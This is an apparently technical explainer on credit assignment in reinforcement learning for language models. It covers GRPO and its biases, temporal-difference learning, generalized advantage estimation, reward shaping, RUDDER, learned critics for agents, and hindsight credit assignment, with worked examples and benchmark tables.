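$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \frac{1}{|o_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|o_i|}\Big[\min\big(w_{i,t}\hat A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(w_{i,t},1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)\,\hat A_i\big) - \beta D_{i,t}\Big]$$

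Here $|o_i|$ is the number of tokens in answer $i$. The term $D_{i,t}$ penalizes the policy for moving away from a reference policy, usually the model before this training. If $x$ is the token's probability under the reference policy divided by its probability under the current one, then $D_{i,t} = x - \log x - 1$, which is 0 when the two probabilities are equal and positive otherwise. Liu and colleagues leave this term out. They argue that it is meant to keep the policy's answers close to those on which a learned reward model is accurate, and that a rule-based verifier doesn't need this.

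If two of eight answers are correct, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so every token of the two correct answers gets an advantage of +1.73 and every token of the six wrong ones gets −0.58. A leave-one-out baseline would give +0.86 and −0.29, which are in the same proportion.

GRPO needs no critic, which means one fewer model to hold in memory, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on training language models. But it needs more samples, because it calculates an answer's advantage only by comparison with the other answers in its group. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 answers per question, scored by a trained reward model. With one round of GRPO, a model with 7 billion parameters improved from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH, a set of competition problems. The training made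 only one update per batch of answers, so the new and old policies were still identical when each update was computed. Every ratio was therefore 1, clipping had no effect, and the method reduced to REINFORCE with a group baseline, a rescaling and the penalty term.

If all the answers in a group get the same reward, every advantage is 0 and the rewards contribute nothing to the gradient. This happens on questions that are too easy or too hard. At a success rate of 1%, a group of 16 contains no success 85% of the time (0.99¹⁶), and even a group of 64 contains none 53% of the time. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) concludes that the questions that most need new ways of reasoning supply no signal.

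### Two biases in GRPO

Liu and colleagues traced two side effects to the divisions in GRPO's formula. The division by $|o_i|$ spreads an answer's advantage over its tokens. In the example above, a wrong answer of 1,000 tokens gets −0.00058 per token, and a wrong answer of 10,000 tokens gets a tenth of that. GRPO therefore penalizes long wrong answers less per token than short ones, and reinforces short correct answers more per token than long ones. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) independently reached the same explanation and supports it with the finding that a model trained on both correct and incorrect answers produced longer outputs than one trained on correct answers alone.

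Answers get longer as reasoning models train, and researchers have often taken that as a sign of deeper reasoning. Liu and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on MATH questions with GRPO and with a corrected version that they call Dr. GRPO ("GRPO done right"). Answers grew longer under both as rewards rose, but they kept growing after rewards levelled off only under GRPO. Dr. GRPO also made wrong answers on the test questions much shorter, without a loss of accuracy. So although some of the lengthening accompanied better results, some came from GRPO's formula. Liu and colleagues found the same division by answer length in all five open-source versions of PPO that they checked, although it isn't in PPO's objective as they state it.

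The other bias comes from dividing by the standard deviation, which gives extra weight to questions that the model nearly always or nearly never gets right. It is easy to overstate. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, describes advantages on such questions as larger than on questions with even odds, but the division gives the advantages in every mixed group the same mean square, 1. The extra weight is relative to what plain subtraction would give. For a question that the model gets right with probability $p$, the standard deviation is $\sigma = \sqrt{p(1-p)}$. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that, for a policy with one logit per question, GRPO's step is proportional to $\sigma$ and Dr. GRPO's to $\sigma^2$:

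| Success rate on the question | GRPO's step, relative to even odds | Dr. GRPO's step, relative to even odds |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1 |
| 10% | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| 1% | 0.20 | 0.04 |

GRPO and Dr. GRPO both give the most weight to questions the model answers correctly about half the time, but GRPO concentrates less on them. Dr. GRPO drops both of GRPO's divisions, dividing by a constant instead of each answer's length, and follows the gradient of the average success rate. With large groups, GRPO instead follows the gradient of the average of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$, which rises steeply when $p$ is close to 0 or 1.

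Whether GRPO's weighting is a fault depends on the aim, and someone who wants progress on the hardest questions may prefer it. In the same paper's simulation of 6,000 such questions with groups of eight, GRPO raised the hardest quarter to a mean success rate of 0.99. But each simulated question had its own parameter, so learning one couldn't help or harm another, whereas in a language model it would. The division by length is harder to defend because it encourages longer wrong answers, which serve no useful aim.

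### How much one result can tell

Newell's worry about "win, lose or draw" applies with more force to pass or fail. The information in a result that comes out as a pass with probability $p$ is at most

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

A pass/fail result carries on average 1 bit of information at a success rate of 50%, 0.81 bits at 25% and 0.08 bits at 1%. At a success rate of 1%, a pass carries 6.6 bits and a failure about 0.014, which fits the earlier finding that replaying a few isolated successes helps so much.

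The bound sets a minimum number of episodes. In the key-and-door task with 1,000 irrelevant choices, a learner that knows only that two of the 1,002 choices matter must identify those two and the correct option for each. There are about two million possibilities, so this takes 21 bits. At 0.81 bits per episode, an agent acting at random needs at least 26 episodes before any method could be certain of the answer.

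A simple method comes fairly close. It keeps a list of the choices that came out the same way in every success so far. Each new success removes about half of the irrelevant choices still on the list, and after 14 successes, or about 56 episodes, usually only the relevant ones are left. REINFORCE instead takes a small step after each batch and discards the episodes, so much of its slowness comes from how it uses the results, not from how little information they contain.

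The bound also doesn't limit how much a model's behaviour can change. A single bit can decide between two elaborate strategies if the model already has both. The bound also doesn't cover all the information in an episode. When an agent runs a program and reads an error message, the message contains information about the world that a pass-or-fail result can't. REINFORCE uses that text as part of the state in which the agent acts, but it learns directly only from the final result. A method that also trained the model to predict such messages would learn more from the same episode.

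### DeepSeek-R1

The best-known test of outcome rewards at scale is DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in 2025. According to Zhang, training with GRPO and a reward only for correct final answers to mathematical problems produced a model that reasons at length before it answers. Liu and colleagues write that for a variant called R1-Zero, DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning directly to its base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, without first training it on worked examples. R1-Zero's performance and the length of its answers rose together, and it often re-examined its own work, a behavior that came to be known as the "aha moment".

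This is strong evidence that uniform credit can work over thousands of tokens, but weaker evidence that the training created the behaviour. Liu and colleagues gave DeepSeek-V3-Base 500 MATH questions and found that it already wrote "wait" and "aha" and went back to check its steps. R1-Zero did so more often, but its answers weren't necessarily more accurate when it did.

Nobody has established how far uniform credit scales beyond that. Zhang judges that it works for shorter trajectories but becomes less informative as agent tasks run to dozens of turns. This general assessment of the field agrees with the noise calculation above, but Zhang did not measure a limit.

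### New abilities or more reliable ones

Researchers usually study this question by comparing pass@1, the chance that a single answer is right, with pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ answers is right. If training raises pass@1 but not pass@k for large $k$, the model has become more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally. In 2024, *DeepSeekMath* found a similar pattern, in which training improved the accuracy of a majority vote among several answers but not pass@k.

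Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, studied the same question on 120 problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination. GRPO training nearly doubled the pass@1 of Qwen3-4B-Base, from 10.0% to 19.3%. The trained model kept a lead of more than eight points up to 64 attempts, but at 256 attempts the two were level:

| Qwen3-4B | 1 attempt | 16 attempts | 64 attempts | 256 attempts |
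|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.3% | 31.0% | 43.3% | 61.6% |
| After GRPO | 19.8% | 39.4% | 51.9% | 61.4% |
| Base model with some of the trained model's tokens | 19.0% | 41.7% | 54.7% | 67.5% |

The table comes from a larger run, so its figures for one attempt differ slightly. Results for large $k$ need some caution on this exam because every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 256 blind guesses would include the right one about 23% of the time. The base model's answers also varied more, which gives it more chances to be right by luck.

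The last row of the table comes from an experiment on which tokens account for the improvement. The base model wrote each solution, but wherever the two models disagreed about the most likely next token, it used the trained model's choice. These substitutions occurred at about 4% of positions and recovered 90.5% of the gain in pass@1. Just forcing the base model to begin with "Alright", the trained model's usual opening, recovered 35% of the gain. A single word can therefore lead the base model to use a better approach it already had. Inserting "Wait" by a fixed rule made the results worse, so the later choices depend on context.

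The 4% is encouraging for credit assignment. GRPO gave every token in an answer the same advantage, yet the trained model preferred a different token at only a few positions, as one would expect if the updates to irrelevant tokens mostly cancel out. They may not cancel completely. Zhang and colleagues examined 38 successful solutions to problems that the base model had failed in all 16 attempts, and found that about three quarters of the replaced tokens were ordinary changes of wording. Some of these changes may matter in ways that are hard to see, and others may be noise from updates that didn't cancel.

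The starting point also affects how large a gain looks. Liu and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which averaged 33.1% across five benchmarks when given the bare question, but only 7.9% when they wrapped the question in the instructions used for R1-Zero. Reinforcement learning could raise the average to about 40% in either case. That is a fivefold improvement from 7.9%, but most of it recovered accuracy lost to the instructions. With better-suited instructions, training on simple school problems nearly doubled the model's accuracy on harder ones. Liu and colleagues interpret this as reinforcing sound habits rather than adding knowledge. A Llama model with little mathematical background gained very little from reinforcement learning until they trained it further on mathematical text.

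*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) defends the opposite view, that outcome rewards can produce abilities the base model lacked. It cites experiments on synthetic tasks in which training raised pass@k substantially, and argues that a model builds new chains of reasoning by perfecting sub-tasks it can already solve. The task with twenty necessary choices shows how this could work. A model that already gets each choice right half the time would almost never complete the task, even in 256 attempts. If training raises its accuracy on each choice to 95%, it succeeds in 36% of single attempts.

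On this account, the two views are closer than they seem, because making each step more reliable can let the model solve problems that were previously out of reach. But the full task can't provide the training signal for that improvement while the model so rarely succeeds at it. The signal has to come from shorter or easier problems that use the same steps and that the model sometimes solves.

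## Learned value estimates and redistributed rewards

In the example with 1,000 irrelevant choices, REINFORCE needed about a thousand episodes because it gives every step in an episode the same credit. With a critic, a model that predicts values, steps within a single episode can get different credit. If the critic's prediction rises from 1/4 to 1/2 when the agent takes the key, that action can get credit for the rise before the agent reaches the door. But the critic has to learn from the same final results, and errors in its predictions can become errors in the credit.

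### Correcting one prediction by the next

The obvious way to train a critic is Monte Carlo estimation, which waits until the episode ends and moves each state's prediction towards the return that followed. Sutton's *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences* (1988) analysed an alternative that corrects each prediction using the next one. Earlier programs, including Samuel's checkers player, had already used such methods, but Sutton thought they remained poorly understood. He proved that they converge in special cases.

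The correction depends on the *temporal-difference error*, or TD error:

$$\delta_t = r_t + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t), \qquad V(s_t) \leftarrow V(s_t) + \alpha\,\delta_t$$

Here $\alpha$ is the learning rate, and the value after the end of the episode is 0. Suppose an agent always passes through the same four states and then receives a reward of 1. Every prediction starts at 0, and $\alpha$ is 1/2.

| After episode | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 |
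|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 | 3/4 |
| 3 | 0 | 1/8 | 1/2 | 7/8 |
| 4 | 1/16 | 5/16 | 11/16 | 15/16 |

In the first episode, only the last step has a TD error. In the second, the step from state 3 to state 4 also has one, because the prediction for state 4 is no longer 0. The reward's effect on the predictions spreads back one state per episode. In a chain of 100 states with a learning rate of 0.1, the prediction for the first state takes about 1,000 episodes to reach 1/2, whereas Monte Carlo estimation takes seven.

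Temporal-difference learning has the advantage when results are noisy. Suppose the agent tries a new route and reaches a state from which, over thousands of earlier episodes, it has succeeded half the time. Monte Carlo estimation records the new route as a 1 or a 0, depending on whether this episode succeeds, whereas temporal-difference learning records 1/2, an estimate that uses all the earlier episodes.

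*Eligibility traces* combine the two methods. Each state has a trace, a number that goes up by 1 when the agent visits the state and is multiplied by $\lambda$ at every later step. Each TD error updates all the states in proportion to their traces. The lecture slides *Eligibility Traces* call this "a short-term, fading memory". In the four-state chain with $\lambda = 0.9$, the first reward immediately raises the predictions to 0.36, 0.41, 0.45 and 0.5. Setting $\lambda$ to 0 reproduces the table above, and setting it to 1 gives Monte Carlo estimation. Traces fade quickly even at $\lambda = 0.9$, falling to 0.12 after 20 steps and to 0.00003 after 100.

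### Generalized advantage estimation

Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, applied the same idea to the advantages that a policy gradient method needs. Their estimate adds up the TD errors from the current step onwards, with less weight on later ones:

$$\hat A_t = \sum_{l=0}^{T-t} (\gamma\lambda)^l\,\delta_{t+l}, \qquad \delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

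PPO normally gets its advantages from this formula. In the key-and-door task, take $\gamma = 1$ and a critic with exact values. The TD errors of the successful episode are 1/4 for the key, 0 for the look and 1/2 for the door, which gives the following credit:

| $\lambda$ | Key | Look | Door |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/4 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 1/2 | 3/8 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 3/4 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

With $\lambda = 0$, each step gets its true advantage. With $\lambda = 1$, the intermediate values cancel, and each step gets the final reward minus the value of the state in which the agent acted, as in REINFORCE with a value baseline.

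With $\lambda = 1$, if the agent takes the key but walks past the door, the key gets −1/4 instead of 3/4. The two outcomes are equally likely, so the average is 1/4, which is correct, but each episode is off by 1/2. This variance comes from the agent's later choice at the door. With $\lambda = 0$, the key gets 1/4 in both episodes, and adding 1,000 irrelevant looks wouldn't add any noise, because each would have a TD error of 0.

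### When the critic is wrong

Suppose the critic predicts 1/4 in every state because it hasn't learned that the key matters. With $\lambda = 0$, the key gets a credit of 0 in every episode, and the door gets 3/4 whenever the agent succeeds. Playing more episodes doesn't help unless the critic improves. With $\lambda = 1$, the key gets 3/4 after a success and −1/4 after a failure, so its average credit is still 1/4.

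A critic's errors can also reverse the credit. If the critic predicts 0.1 with the key and 0.4 without it, then with $\lambda = 0$ taking the key gets −0.15 and leaving it gets +0.15, so the agent learns to leave the key. With $\lambda = 1$, the critic is only a baseline, so its errors can add noise but can't change the average update.

This systematic error is called bias. Schulman and colleagues consider it more harmful than variance, because more data reduces variance, while bias can lead the agent to a poor policy even with unlimited data. They therefore looked for a compromise value of $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. In balancing a pole on a cart, the agent improved fastest with $\lambda$ between 0.92 and 0.98. For a simulated two-legged robot learning to walk, the best values were between 0.96 and 0.99, and the robot had a stable gait after the equivalent of 5.8 days of practice. They found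 that $\lambda = 0$ caused too much bias and performed poorly. The robot received rewards at every step, including one for forward speed, so these experiments don't show which $\lambda$ works best when the only reward comes at the end.

A critic can also fit its data too closely. If it memorized the returns of the current batch before the policy update, every TD error would be 0 and the policy would learn nothing from that batch. Schulman and colleagues therefore update the policy before the critic.

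### Discounting and distant causes

A discount factor $\gamma$ below 1 also reduces noise, and Schulman and colleagues use it for this purpose even though they aim to maximize the undiscounted total reward. As a rule of thumb, discounting removes effects that take much longer than $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 100 steps away counts for 37% of its size, and a reward 1,000 steps away for 0.004%.

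If the agent must take the key 1,000 steps before it reaches the door, the discounted advantage of taking it is about 0.00001. An agent choosing between the key and an immediate reward of 0.001 would leave the key. A perfect critic doesn't solve this, because it would predict the discounted return, which is the wrong quantity. The walking robot made 100 decisions per second, so the best discount factors, 0.99 to 0.995, correspond to horizons of one or two seconds. That may be long enough for most of the effects of a bad step to appear. By the same rule, a language model that writes 20,000 tokens before its answer needs a $\gamma$ of about 0.99995 for the reward to reach the first token.

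The factor $\lambda$ works differently. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\lambda = 0.96$, each TD error contributes to the credit of only about the last 20 actions. An earlier action can still get the right credit if the critic's prediction changes right after it. A low $\lambda$ is therefore harmless when the critic is accurate, which is probably why Schulman and colleagues found that the best $\lambda$ was well below the best $\gamma$.

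### Shaping rewards with a potential

A designer can also make rewards less sparse by hand. But a bonus of 0.3 for picking up the key is risky if the agent can put the key down again, because it could collect the bonus over and over and never open the door. *Potential-based reward shaping*, which Schulman and colleagues trace to Ng and colleagues (1999), avoids this. The designer gives every state a potential $\Phi(s)$, and each step earns the change in potential on top of its ordinary reward:

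$$\tilde r_t = r_t + \gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$$

If holding the key has a potential of 0.3 and $\gamma$ is 1, picking it up earns 0.3 and putting it down costs 0.3.

To see that shaping preserves the optimal policy, add up the discounted rewards of a whole episode. The potential of each intermediate state appears twice, as $+\gamma^{t+1}\Phi(s_{t+1})$ from the step that enters the state and as $-\gamma^{t+1}\Phi(s_{t+1})$ from the step that leaves it. These cancel, and only the two ends remain:

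$$\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^t\,\tilde r_t = \sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^t\,r_t + \gamma^{T+1}\Phi(s_{T+1}) - \Phi(s_0)$$

If the potential is 0 wherever an episode ends, the shaped return is the original return minus $\Phi(s_0)$. The agent's choices don't affect the starting state, so every policy's expected return falls by the same amount and the best policy remains the best. Without this condition, an agent could end the episode holding the key and keep its potential of 0.3, which would give it a reason to hold the key whether or not it used the key on the door.

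The proof holds for any potential, even a useless or misleading one, so it doesn't guarantee faster learning. The ideal potential is the value function. With that potential, the shaped rewards in the successful key-and-door episode are 1/4, 0 and 1/2, the same as the TD errors, and no action has a delayed effect on the expected reward. Schulman and colleagues point out that generalized advantage estimation is equivalent to shaping the rewards with the critic as the potential and then discounting them by the extra factor $\lambda$.

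### RUDDER

*RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018) replaces the final reward with new rewards at each step. It trains an LSTM, a neural network with a memory, to predict the whole episode's return at every step, using only the part of the episode so far. Each step's new reward is the change in this prediction. If the last prediction differs from the actual return, RUDDER adds the difference at the end, so the new rewards have the same total as the original ones.

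In the key-and-door task, a perfect model predicts 1/2 once the agent takes the key, still 1/2 after the look, and 1 when the door opens. If the prediction before the first action counts as 0, the step rewards are 1/2, 0 and 1/2. If the agent takes the key but walks past the door, the rewards are 1/2, 0 and −1/2. After taking the key, the agent is equally likely to get +1/2 or −1/2 at the door, so its expected future reward is 0. The agent can therefore judge any action by averaging the reward that immediately follows it.

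Arjona-Medina and colleagues give the example of a key and a door, where the state at the door already includes whether the agent has the key. A network could predict the reward from that last state alone, without using the moment when the agent picked up the key. They therefore feed the LSTM the differences between consecutive states. The entry for the key changes only when the agent takes it, so the network has to store that event in memory and assigns it credit.

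With exact predictions in a deterministic task, RUDDER gives the same rewards as shaping with the value function, except that its first reward includes the starting value of 1/4. In practice, RUDDER differs because its model learns from complete episodes and doesn't have to pass a reward back one state at a time. Any error that two consecutive predictions share also cancels when RUDDER subtracts one from the other. Arjona-Medina and colleagues argue that errors cancel more often with an LSTM, which carries information forward, than with a network that evaluates each state separately. In one of their tasks, the agent had learned the right behaviour while the LSTM's predictions were still too inaccurate to serve as a critic.

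They prove two main results, for tasks with finitely many states and actions, episodes that end, and no discounting. Any redistribution that preserves the total reward of every episode also preserves the optimal policies, however bad the predictions are. Removing the delay completely requires more. The average reward for each step must equal the change in action value under the current policy:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[R_{t+1} \mid s_{t-1},a_{t-1},s_t,a_t\big] = Q^\pi(s_t,a_t) - Q^\pi(s_{t-1},a_{t-1})$$

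The right rewards therefore change as the policy improves, so the LSTM has to keep learning. Neither result guarantees that the agent will find an optimal policy, since training can converge to a worse one.

### What RUDDER's experiments found

One experiment tests whether noise hides the effect of an early decision. The agent's first action sends it down one of two branches, one of which has a bonus. Random events along the way then add to or subtract from the final reward, whatever the agent does. Arjona-Medina and colleagues compared RUDDER with Monte Carlo estimation and with Q-learning, a temporal-difference method for action values, here with eligibility traces. The table gives the mean number of episodes that each method needed over 100 trials:

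| Delay in steps | RUDDER | Monte Carlo | Q-learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3,520 | 10,921 | 66,141 |
| 20 | 3,814 | 22,911 | 171,572 |
| 30 | 3,667 | 41,922 | 305,894 |

RUDDER's learning time hardly changed with the delay, while tripling the delay slowed Q-learning by less than a factor of five. These results don't support the paper's description of RUDDER's advantage over Q-learning as exponential in the delay.

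Arjona-Medina and colleagues also compared RUDDER with potential-based shaping, on a task where two correct moves at the start lose the agent 50 points immediately but gain it 150 at the end. Any other opening gains 50 immediately and nothing later. With a delay of 20 steps, RUDDER needed about 1,100 episodes, the best form of shaping about 36,000 and Q-learning about 187,000. They left out Monte Carlo estimation, which they acknowledge solves this task very quickly. The result therefore shows an advantage only over methods that pass rewards back through learned values.

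They also trained PPO with and without RUDDER on 52 Atari games, for 200 million frames per game with three random seeds. RUDDER learned faster on 32 games and plain PPO on 20. RUDDER had the higher final score on 29 games and PPO on 23. If a coin toss decided each game, a split at least this uneven would occur about half the time. The benefit was clearer on four games selected for their delayed rewards. For example, RUDDER raised the final score from 56 to 192 in Bowling and from 820 to 1,350 in Venture.

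Some other scores fell sharply, including Gopher's, which dropped from 102,916 to 23,367. Arjona-Medina and colleagues attribute most of the failures they examined to the LSTM, which produced false rewards in Hero and overfitted to the first levels of Qbert. In Montezuma's Revenge, both versions scored 0 because there was no success to redistribute. The Atari version departs from the theory. It splits games into chunks of 512 steps and uses the critic to estimate what comes after an unfinished chunk. It also mixes the original and redistributed rewards, giving the redistributed ones more weight when the LSTM predicts returns well.

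Later methods simplify the redistribution. *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023) describes a method that trains a network to give each step a reward so that the rewards add up to the episode's return. A variant, RRD, fits the return using only a random subset of the steps, which takes less computation but is somewhat less accurate. IRCR gives every step an equal share of the return and, like REINFORCE, relies on averaging over many episodes.

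### Critics for language agents

Critics take up memory and are hard to train, as *DeepSeekMath* described, so many language model developers have stopped using them. For short answers, a group average is a substitute that takes little compute. In long agent tasks, though, it can't distinguish a wrong command from the correct ones around it, so researchers have returned to critics.

Liu, Kai and colleagues (2026), in *From Outcomes to Steps*, tested whether PPO's critic can tell better actions from worse ones. They took an agent partway through a task, sampled several next actions and ran several rollouts after each to estimate its value. They checked how often the critic ranked pairs of actions in the same order as the rollouts. They used ALFWorld, in which the agent does household chores through text commands, and WebShop, a simulated online shop. The critic ranked actions less accurately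 the further they were from the end of the task, and its accuracy was close to chance in the most distant third of decisions. Accuracy generally improved during training, but unevenly.

This supports the case against ordinary critics, although the test itself may cause part of the decline. Early in a task, many actions may be about equally good, and the rollout estimates are noisy. For example, with eight rollouts per action and a 50% success rate, each estimate would have a standard error of 0.18, so even a perfect critic would often rank actions differently from the rollouts when their values differ by less than that.

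Their own method, SCALE, keeps the usual critic and adds a second output that predicts the probability $p_t$ that the agent will complete the task. The change in this probability gives each action extra credit:

$$\hat A_t = \hat A_t^V + \beta c\,\hat A_t^S, \qquad \hat A_t^S = \sum_{l=0}^{T-t-1} \lambda_S^l\,\big(p_{t+l+1} - p_{t+l}\big)$$

Here the agent takes $T$ actions, and $p_T$ is the actual result, 1 or 0. $\hat A_t^V$ is the ordinary generalized advantage estimate, $\lambda_S$ has the same role as $\lambda$, and $\beta$ is a fixed weight. The factor $c$ measures how well the success predictions match actual results, and it drops to 0 if they are no better than always predicting the average success rate. Like the Atari version of RUDDER, SCALE therefore uses learned credit only to the extent that the predictions have been accurate.

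Liu, Kai and colleagues also prove that if every predicted success probability is within $\varepsilon$ of the true one, the success credit ranks two actions correctly on average whenever their true success probabilities differ by more than $2\varepsilon$. With errors of up to 0.05, the guarantee covers differences above 0.1. A single early action in a long task may well change the success probability by less than that, and more rollouts can't remove the bias.

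The following success rates, in percent, are for agents based on Qwen2.5-7B. ScienceWorld is a set of simulated science experiments.

| Method | Source of credit | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Critic for returns | 80.4 | 24.0 | 68.7 |
| GRPO | Group average, no critic | 77.6 | 49.1 | 66.1 |
| BEACON | Milestones, no critic | 94.5 | 64.3 | 79.7 |
| CAPO | Critic for whole actions | 94.5 | 61.8 | 78.0 |
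| SCALE | Critic for returns and success | 97.4 | 66.5 | 83.8 |

GRPO beat PPO in eight of ten comparisons when the other models and two tool-use benchmarks are included, so training with an ordinary critic usually gave worse results than training without one. CAPO and SCALE show that a better critic can reverse this. BEACON comes within about four points of SCALE without a critic, but it relies on milestones within the task, which not every task has.

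On AppWorld, where agents operate simulated apps, SCALE averaged 49.1% with the Qwen3-8B model and 44.0% without the success credit. When the credit used only the immediate change in predicted success, equivalent to $\lambda_S = 0$, the score fell to 31.1%, lower than with no success credit. Schulman and colleagues had found the same weakness in one-step estimates for robots. Removing the success prediction entirely should leave something close to PPO, but that version scored 39.9%, compared with 26.7% for PPO. More than half of SCALE's lead over PPO on AppWorld therefore seems to come from something other than predicting success.

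## Credit in hindsight and by rerunning from a midpoint

A critic predicts how an episode will end before it ends. Once the episode is over, the agent can use the result to judge its earlier actions. *Hindsight credit assignment* compares an action's probability beforehand with its probability given the result. If every successful episode contains an action that the agent takes only half the time, that action probably contributed to the successes. The agent can also do without a critic by returning to a state in the middle of the episode, running the policy from there several times and counting the successes.

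### How a result changes the odds

*Hindsight Credit Assignment* (Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues, 2019) uses a model that predicts the action from the return, the reverse of what a value function does. The model outputs the hindsight probability $h(a \mid s, g)$, which is the probability that the agent took action $a$ in state $s$, given that the return $g$ followed. In the key-and-door task, the agent takes the key in half of all episodes but in every successful one. Knowing that an episode succeeded therefore raises the probability that the agent took the key from 1/2 to 1, but leaves the probability that it looked left at 1/2.

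Bayes' rule relates this change to the action's effect on the return:

$$\frac{h(a \mid s, g)}{\pi(a \mid s)} = \frac{P(g \mid s, a)}{P(g \mid s)}$$

The right-hand side divides the probability of the return after the action by its probability from that state overall. With this ratio we can calculate the value of the state using only episodes in which the agent took $a$, by reweighting their returns:

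$$V^\pi(s) = \sum_g g\,P(g \mid s) = \sum_g g\,P(g \mid s,a)\,\frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{h(a \mid s,g)} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{h(a \mid s,G)}\,G \;\Big|\; s,a\right]$$

The action value is the plain average return of the same episodes, and subtracting the state value from it gives the advantage:

$$A^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(1 - \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{h(a \mid s,G)}\right) G \;\Big|\; s,a\right]$$

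The quantity inside the expectation is the credit for one episode. In a successful key-and-door episode, the key gets (1 − 1/2) × 1 = 1/2 and the look gets (1 − 1) × 1 = 0. Every successful episode also includes opening the door with the key, so that step gets 1/2 too. Every step of a failed episode gets 0. Half of the episodes with the key succeed, so the key's average credit is 1/4, which is its advantage. The look gets 0 in every episode, whereas REINFORCE gives it 0 only on average.

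These credits match the Shapley shares and RUDDER's step rewards for the same episode, but only by coincidence. If the agent opened the door nine times in ten, the hindsight credits would be 1/2 for the key and 1/10 for the door.

### An action that never succeeds

The formula gives the wrong credit for leaving the key. Every episode in which the agent leaves it returns 0, so the formula gives a credit of 0, but the advantage is −1/4. The starting state's value of 1/4 comes from successful episodes, and reweighting episodes that all fail can't recover it. The theorem therefore assumes that $h(a \mid s,g)$ is above zero for every return $g$ that can occur from the state, which means that each of those returns must still be possible after the action. Fatal mistakes violate this assumption because they make success impossible, and they are among the actions an agent most needs to identify.

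The harm is limited in this task, because taking the key still gets positive credit and the average update points the right way, at half the proper size. With other rewards, the policy can settle on the wrong behaviour. In the earlier choice between an action that earns 2 and one that earns 1, suppose the agent picks the better action with probability $p$. The return identifies the action taken, so both hindsight probabilities are 1, and the credits are $2(1-p)$ for the better action and $p$ for the worse. At $p = 2/3$ the credits are equal and the average update is zero. Above that point, the updates push the agent back towards the worse action.

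The formula can also be very noisy when the condition only just holds. Suppose an agent without the key had a 1% chance of succeeding. The starting value would be 0.255, and a success without the key would give the choice to leave it a credit of 1 − 0.255/0.01 = −24.5. The average credit over episodes without the key is the correct −0.245, but 99 out of 100 of those episodes contribute nothing to it.

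Harutyunyan and colleagues also prove a version that averages over all episodes from the state, whichever action the agent took:

$$A^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\left(\frac{h(a \mid s,G)}{\pi(a \mid s)} - 1\right) G \;\Big|\; s\right]$$

It requires only that the policy sometimes takes the action. Each success now gives +1 to taking the key and −1 to leaving it. One episode in four succeeds, so the averages are +1/4 and −1/4. The agent therefore also learns about leaving the key from episodes in which it took the key.

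### Counterfactual contribution analysis

The return can poorly reflect an action's effect when it includes rewards that have nothing to do with the action. Harutyunyan and colleagues tested their methods on a task in which only the first action affected the final reward and the steps in between added random rewards. Their return-based method did only about as well as an ordinary policy gradient, because it had to account for the noise in the return. Another version, which conditions on a later state instead of the return, handled the noise best.

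Meulemans, Schug and colleagues (2023), in *Would I have gotten that reward?*, found a flaw in using states to assign credit in hindsight. A state often records how the agent got there. If the final state of the key-and-door task includes which way the agent looked, the hindsight probability of that look is 1, and the look gets as much credit as picking up the key. They prove that the state-based method reduces to REINFORCE when every sequence of actions leads to a different state. This is always the case for a language model if the state is all the text written so far.

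Their alternative, counterfactual contribution analysis (COCOA), conditions on the reward or on a description of the rewarding object. The *contribution coefficient* of an action is

$$w(s,a,u) = \frac{P(a \mid s,u)}{\pi(a \mid s)} - 1$$

where $u$ is a rewarding outcome that the agent reaches later. The coefficient is positive if the action makes the outcome more likely and 0 if it makes no difference. COCOA multiplies each later reward by the coefficient of every possible action, so it avoids the missing −1/4 as well as the false credit for the look. With exact coefficients, the average update is correct as long as $u$ contains everything needed to predict the reward.

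In the earlier example with 1,000 irrelevant choices and one shared weight, exact coefficients would reduce the variance of the update from 63 to 0.19, so three episodes would be as informative as 1,000 with REINFORCE. But the agent has to learn the coefficients from its own successes. After 20 successes, its estimate of the share that include a look to the left will typically be off by about 0.11, so the irrelevant choices still get some credit. This credit stays in the updates until more data corrects the estimate.

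Meulemans and colleagues tested COCOA on a track where the agent can pick up a key at the first step, collects apples of varying value on the way, and can use the key to open a door to a treasure at the end. When the key and door were 100 steps apart and the coefficients were exact, COCOA solved the task almost at once, as fast as a method given exact action values, while the two older hindsight methods barely improved on REINFORCE. COCOA also needed fewer episodes than the alternatives when neural networks had to learn the coefficients and values. An action-value network has to predict the total reward from apples and treasure together, whereas COCOA can learn that picking up the key doesn't affect the apple rewards. When one kind of apple was worth the same as the treasure, the version of COCOA that distinguished outcomes only by the size of their reward did noticeably worse, but a version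 that learned features of the rewarding objects still did well.

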